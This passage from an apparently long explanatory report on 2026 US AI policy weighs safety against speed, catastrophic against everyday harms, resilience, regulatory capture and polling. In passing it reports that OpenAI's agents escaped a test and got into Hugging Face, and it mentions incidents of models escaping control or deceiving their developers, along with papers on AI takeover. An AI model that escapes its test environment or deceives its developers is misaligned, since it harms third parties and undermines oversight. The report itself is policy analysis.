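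Insurers can also help assess disasters that have never happened. Under the federal terrorism insurance program, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI, with one group writing detailed scenarios and another, working independently, estimating their likelihood and cost. That separation could help because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The process would identify some overlooked disasters, but nobody would know how many remained.

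### Do safety and speed always conflict?

The break-even example assumes that safety measures delay a release, but measures such as incident reporting, protection of model weights and DNA screening need not do so. Without a delay, a measure would break even if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion event by about 0.01 percentage points, rather than 0.42.

Spending more on safety can also save time. A model worth $50 billion a year brings in about $137 million a day. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million, as Representative Obernolte proposed, would cost less than that. If reviews are mandatory and understaffing slows them, the extra $90 million would pay for itself by shortening a single review by 16 hours. Developers could save more time by letting testers begin before training ends, although the testers would have to repeat some of their work on the finished model.

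Safety measures may also make customers more willing to use AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors. Electricity posed a similar problem in the 1890s, and insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with its hazards. Standards for AI agents could similarly encourage adoption, though an audit for catastrophic risk would do little for a business worried about invoice errors.

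Preventing accidents can also avoid delays in development. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. A much worse accident might lead Congress to halt a whole class of models. If a six-month halt cost $25 billion, a rule that cut the yearly chance of a halt by 10 percentage points would save an expected $2.5 billion a year, not counting the direct harm avoided.

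Safety and progress conflict when the only way to reduce a danger is to wait or to give up a useful ability. A developer that finds a serious biological risk the week before release may need months to build safeguards, and extra staff will not remove all of the delay. A filter that blocks dangerous virology questions will also block some vaccine researchers unless the developer can check who they are. Officials then have to decide how much benefit to give up for a reduction in risk that they can estimate only roughly.

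## Should catastrophic risk come before other harms from AI?

Congress has good reasons to act early on catastrophic risk, but few of them require it to neglect discrimination, fraud, job loss or harm to children. Work on catastrophic risk competes with work on these other harms mainly for committee time and the attention of a few officials. In 2026 polls, Americans wanted the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. More saw a high risk of hacking and job losses than of human extinction.

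### Why catastrophe might come first

A court can order an employer to hire and compensate someone its software wrongly rejected, but it can't bring back people who died in an epidemic, and a developer that owed more than it owned couldn't fully compensate their families. Small, frequent harms may also show lawmakers what the law is missing, while they might learn this from a catastrophe only after it was too late to prevent it.

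Malware or a pathogen can spread across the country. A state that pays to prevent such a disaster mostly protects people who live elsewhere, so it will tend to spend too little. By contrast, a landlord's biased screening software mainly harms the state's residents, and their legislature can deal with it.

A law on catastrophic risk would also regulate few companies, perhaps a dozen developers, while a law on AI in hiring could apply to hundreds of thousands of employers.

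These are reasons to act quickly and at the federal level. They don't show that catastrophes will cause more harm in total, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely catastrophes are. Smaller harms can be irreversible too. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, a lawsuit can't undo the death.

Congress already treats catastrophic risk as among its top priorities in AI policy. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a column for a privacy professionals' association, called legislation on catastrophic risk one of the only kinds of AI legislation to gain momentum that year. The June draft of the Great American AI Act left out discrimination by AI models and the use of copyrighted work in training.

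### Harms that are already happening

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other AI researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulation to address these existing harms first.

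Ranking harms by size can also hide a judgment about whose losses count. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that this approach tends to reproduce existing inequalities and exclude marginalized groups. In Michigan, for example, an automated state system falsely accused roughly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, before the current generation of AI. Some lost wages and tax refunds, but the harm would have fallen far below a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

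Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about AI's immediate harms is partly an empirical question. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The participants were members of the public, however, and the result may not apply to congressional committees, which have a fixed number of hearing days to divide among issues.

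The June draft is weak evidence that catastrophic risk displaced the other subjects. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the omission of discrimination to Republican hostility to the topic, so a draft that didn't address catastrophic risk would probably have left it out too. Child safety was missing because the House Energy and Commerce Committee was already handling it in another package of bills. The draft did include higher penalties for AI-assisted fraud and measures to track AI's effects on jobs.

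### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI needs exceptional rules. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to change the economy. They want policy to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

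They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public and training keeps getting cheaper, so keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require ever stricter controls. If someone stole and leaked a model's weights, a country that had relied on these controls would have few other defenses.

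Resilience measures such as DNA screening and hospital backups act later in the chain of events, and they help whether or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to fuzzers, programs that test software for flaws by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, but they became a standard tool for defenders.

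In May, the journalist Derek Thompson took up their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but he thinks its risks are different because models develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't foresee. In his view, that could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They consider a government intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, the more of these features it has:

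- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Much of the FRONTIER Act is fairly ordinary by this test. The two researchers favor transparency, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections whatever AI turns out to be. They also accept that early government testing could give defenders time to prepare. An emergency order against a model would have the first two features, but Congress would have authorized it and a court could eventually review it. The export controls that removed Anthropic's models from the market in June come closer to having all three features.

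*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. It argues that continuing to improve defenses as adversaries improve their attacks matters more when a technology is abnormal.

The case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where people outside AI companies control most of the defenses, and weaker for loss of control inside a company. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept OpenAI's agents out in July, but only OpenAI could have isolated its own test. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open models, which they value for resilience, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one appeared.

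Resilience is expensive as well. Spending $500,000 on security at each of about 6,000 American hospitals would total $3 billion, and power companies, schools and local governments would need help too. The two researchers think governments neglect this work because it requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Rules on models could therefore be a reasonable second choice when Congress won't pay for resilience, provided they don't become an excuse for leaving hospitals exposed.

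### Do warnings protect large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its coding tool, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said the company was trying to frighten people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

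Fixed costs are one way this could happen. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue spends less than 1 percent of it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue spends all of it. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem because the heaviest duty, hiring a licensed verifier, would fall on the companies said to benefit. But some startups would still have to pay for yearly audits.

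Tiers help open-weight developers less because their difficulty is not mainly cost. They can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded, so the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement might force a covered company to stop publishing weights altogether, unless the final rules made an exception.

Restricting open-weight models would also hurt people other than the developer. Outside researchers use open weights to study how models fail, and small companies use them to build products without depending on a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if most software relied on two or three closed models, one flaw could expose all of it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

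A rule that helps closed developers may still be correct, because open weights make safeguards easier to remove. A company's motives are also poor evidence about whether a danger exists. Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, found that two of OpenAI's could break into a hardened network. The large companies don't all want the same thing, either. NetChoice, an industry group, opposed the audits in the June draft.

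Lawmakers can guard against regulatory capture by assessing each requirement separately. Incident reporting costs companies little and gives none of them much of an advantage. A shutdown requirement could remove a whole class of competitors, so it needs much stronger evidence that the models it covers are dangerous and that safer ways of releasing them would not be enough.

### What the single-incident test leaves out

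Suppose 2,000 clinics use a model that sometimes gives bad advice, and that advice causes one death per clinic every ten years. That comes to 200 deaths a year, or about $2.8 billion in harm at the Transportation Department's value for a prevented death. None of this harm would count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, because the deaths come from separate incidents.

Small failures can also weaken a society until it can't cope with a large one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an "accumulative" path, in which disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic instability weaken institutions until a further shock causes collapse. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats AI accidents as normal and recurring. He argues that even a modest advantage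 in resilience could compound into a decisive one for a country.

Other harms may occur without an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence as AI replaces them. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and labor, which gives citizens some power over them. If AI did most of the work, a government might have less reason to listen to its citizens. A small group that controlled the best systems might gain a great deal of power without breaking a law or hurting 50 people at once.

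A broader definition of catastrophic risk would not suit the bill well. The Secretary of Commerce can halt a model that is about to help someone release a pathogen, but an order to halt growing inequality or a slow loss of public influence would have no clear target, and such a vague power would be easy to abuse. Antitrust, labor and election laws deal with these problems more directly, though legislators wrote most of those laws before AI could do much work.

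Officials could also collect information about smaller failures without treating each as a catastrophe. If clinics reported harmful advice to one office, someone might notice the 200 deaths in the first year. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports wouldn't reveal them, because the model had neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The European Union's rules come closer to this kind of reporting because they cover even a single death.

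### Where the priorities compete

Agencies with few experts have to choose which AI harms to work on. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, but the agency has about a tenth of that, and money it spends on testing AI models for pathogen risks can't pay for tests of chatbots that children use. Some senior officials also have several jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, and is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

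Legislative time is even scarcer. The Energy and Commerce Committee has both the FRONTIER Act and the child safety package. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia's chip sales to China and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance, according to Lau and colleagues. A special House panel on AI could take on some of this work, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with leaders from both parties, can help write bills but can't hold official hearings or vote bills out of committee.

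Preemption creates the most direct conflict when Congress blocks state laws on one kind of harm in exchange for federal duties on another. The failed 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws would have blocked state rules on discrimination, for example, while the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption would mostly leave them in place.

In other areas, addressing catastrophic risk mostly doesn't conflict with addressing other harms. Courts can enforce existing laws on fraud and employment discrimination while Commerce Department staff read safety frameworks. Whistleblower protections can cover both an engineer who reports a biased lending model and one who reports the theft of a model.

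### What the public ranks first

Americans ranked AI low among national issues early in 2026. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), done in March for the climate coalition America Is All In, repeatedly asked people to choose which issue they believed was "the most important facing America today." AI came 30th of 40, though it was rising faster than any other issue. In November, most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

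An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken October 9–13, asked how high a risk they saw of several possible consequences of AI's growth, and hacking ranked first. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The figure was 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54 percent for greater economic inequality and 33 percent for human extinction.

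This list doesn't show what people want the government to do first. Someone may think extinction unlikely but still want officials to prevent it, and "hacking" includes break-ins far too small to be catastrophes. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll in which AP-NORC asked directly about government priorities. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation.

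People could rate both goals highly because they didn't have to choose between them. When voters were asked which worried them more, they tended to pick economic disruption over AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). The public also fears misuse more than autonomous AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults also found greater concern about misuse, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

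The most widely quoted figure comes from an NBC News exit poll of the midterm elections. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the combined 56 percent refers to AI and data centers together. Voters could name several major factors, so the figure doesn't mean that AI decided the election. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called such claims "wish-casting" and described the vote as a referendum on Trump and his economy.

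The exit poll is even weaker evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, quality of life in 15 percent and utility bills in 10 percent, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. A voter who opposes a data center because of its water use may have no opinion on whether AI raises the risk of biological weapons.

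### Which views cross party lines

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, called partisan differences negligible. Most of its questions had respondents choose between a policy and the strongest objection to it. Polls about how worried people are find larger partisan gaps. The last row of the table comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the other rows come from the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

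| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Oppose a new data center in their community | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
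| AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Majorities in all three groups want more regulation, and did before the summer's incidents. In a February–March survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities in every group. Most Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also agreed that human control and protecting workers mattered. They differed more on other priorities, with Republicans giving more weight to growth and competition with China and Democrats to the environment.

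The parties differ by 30 points on inequality and 16 on extinction, while majorities of both see a high risk of hacking. This may help explain why bills about cyberattacks and weapons had sponsors from both parties while discrimination was dropped from the June draft. Democrats can hold more hearings on inequality and discrimination from January, but a bill on either would still need some Republican votes to pass the Senate.
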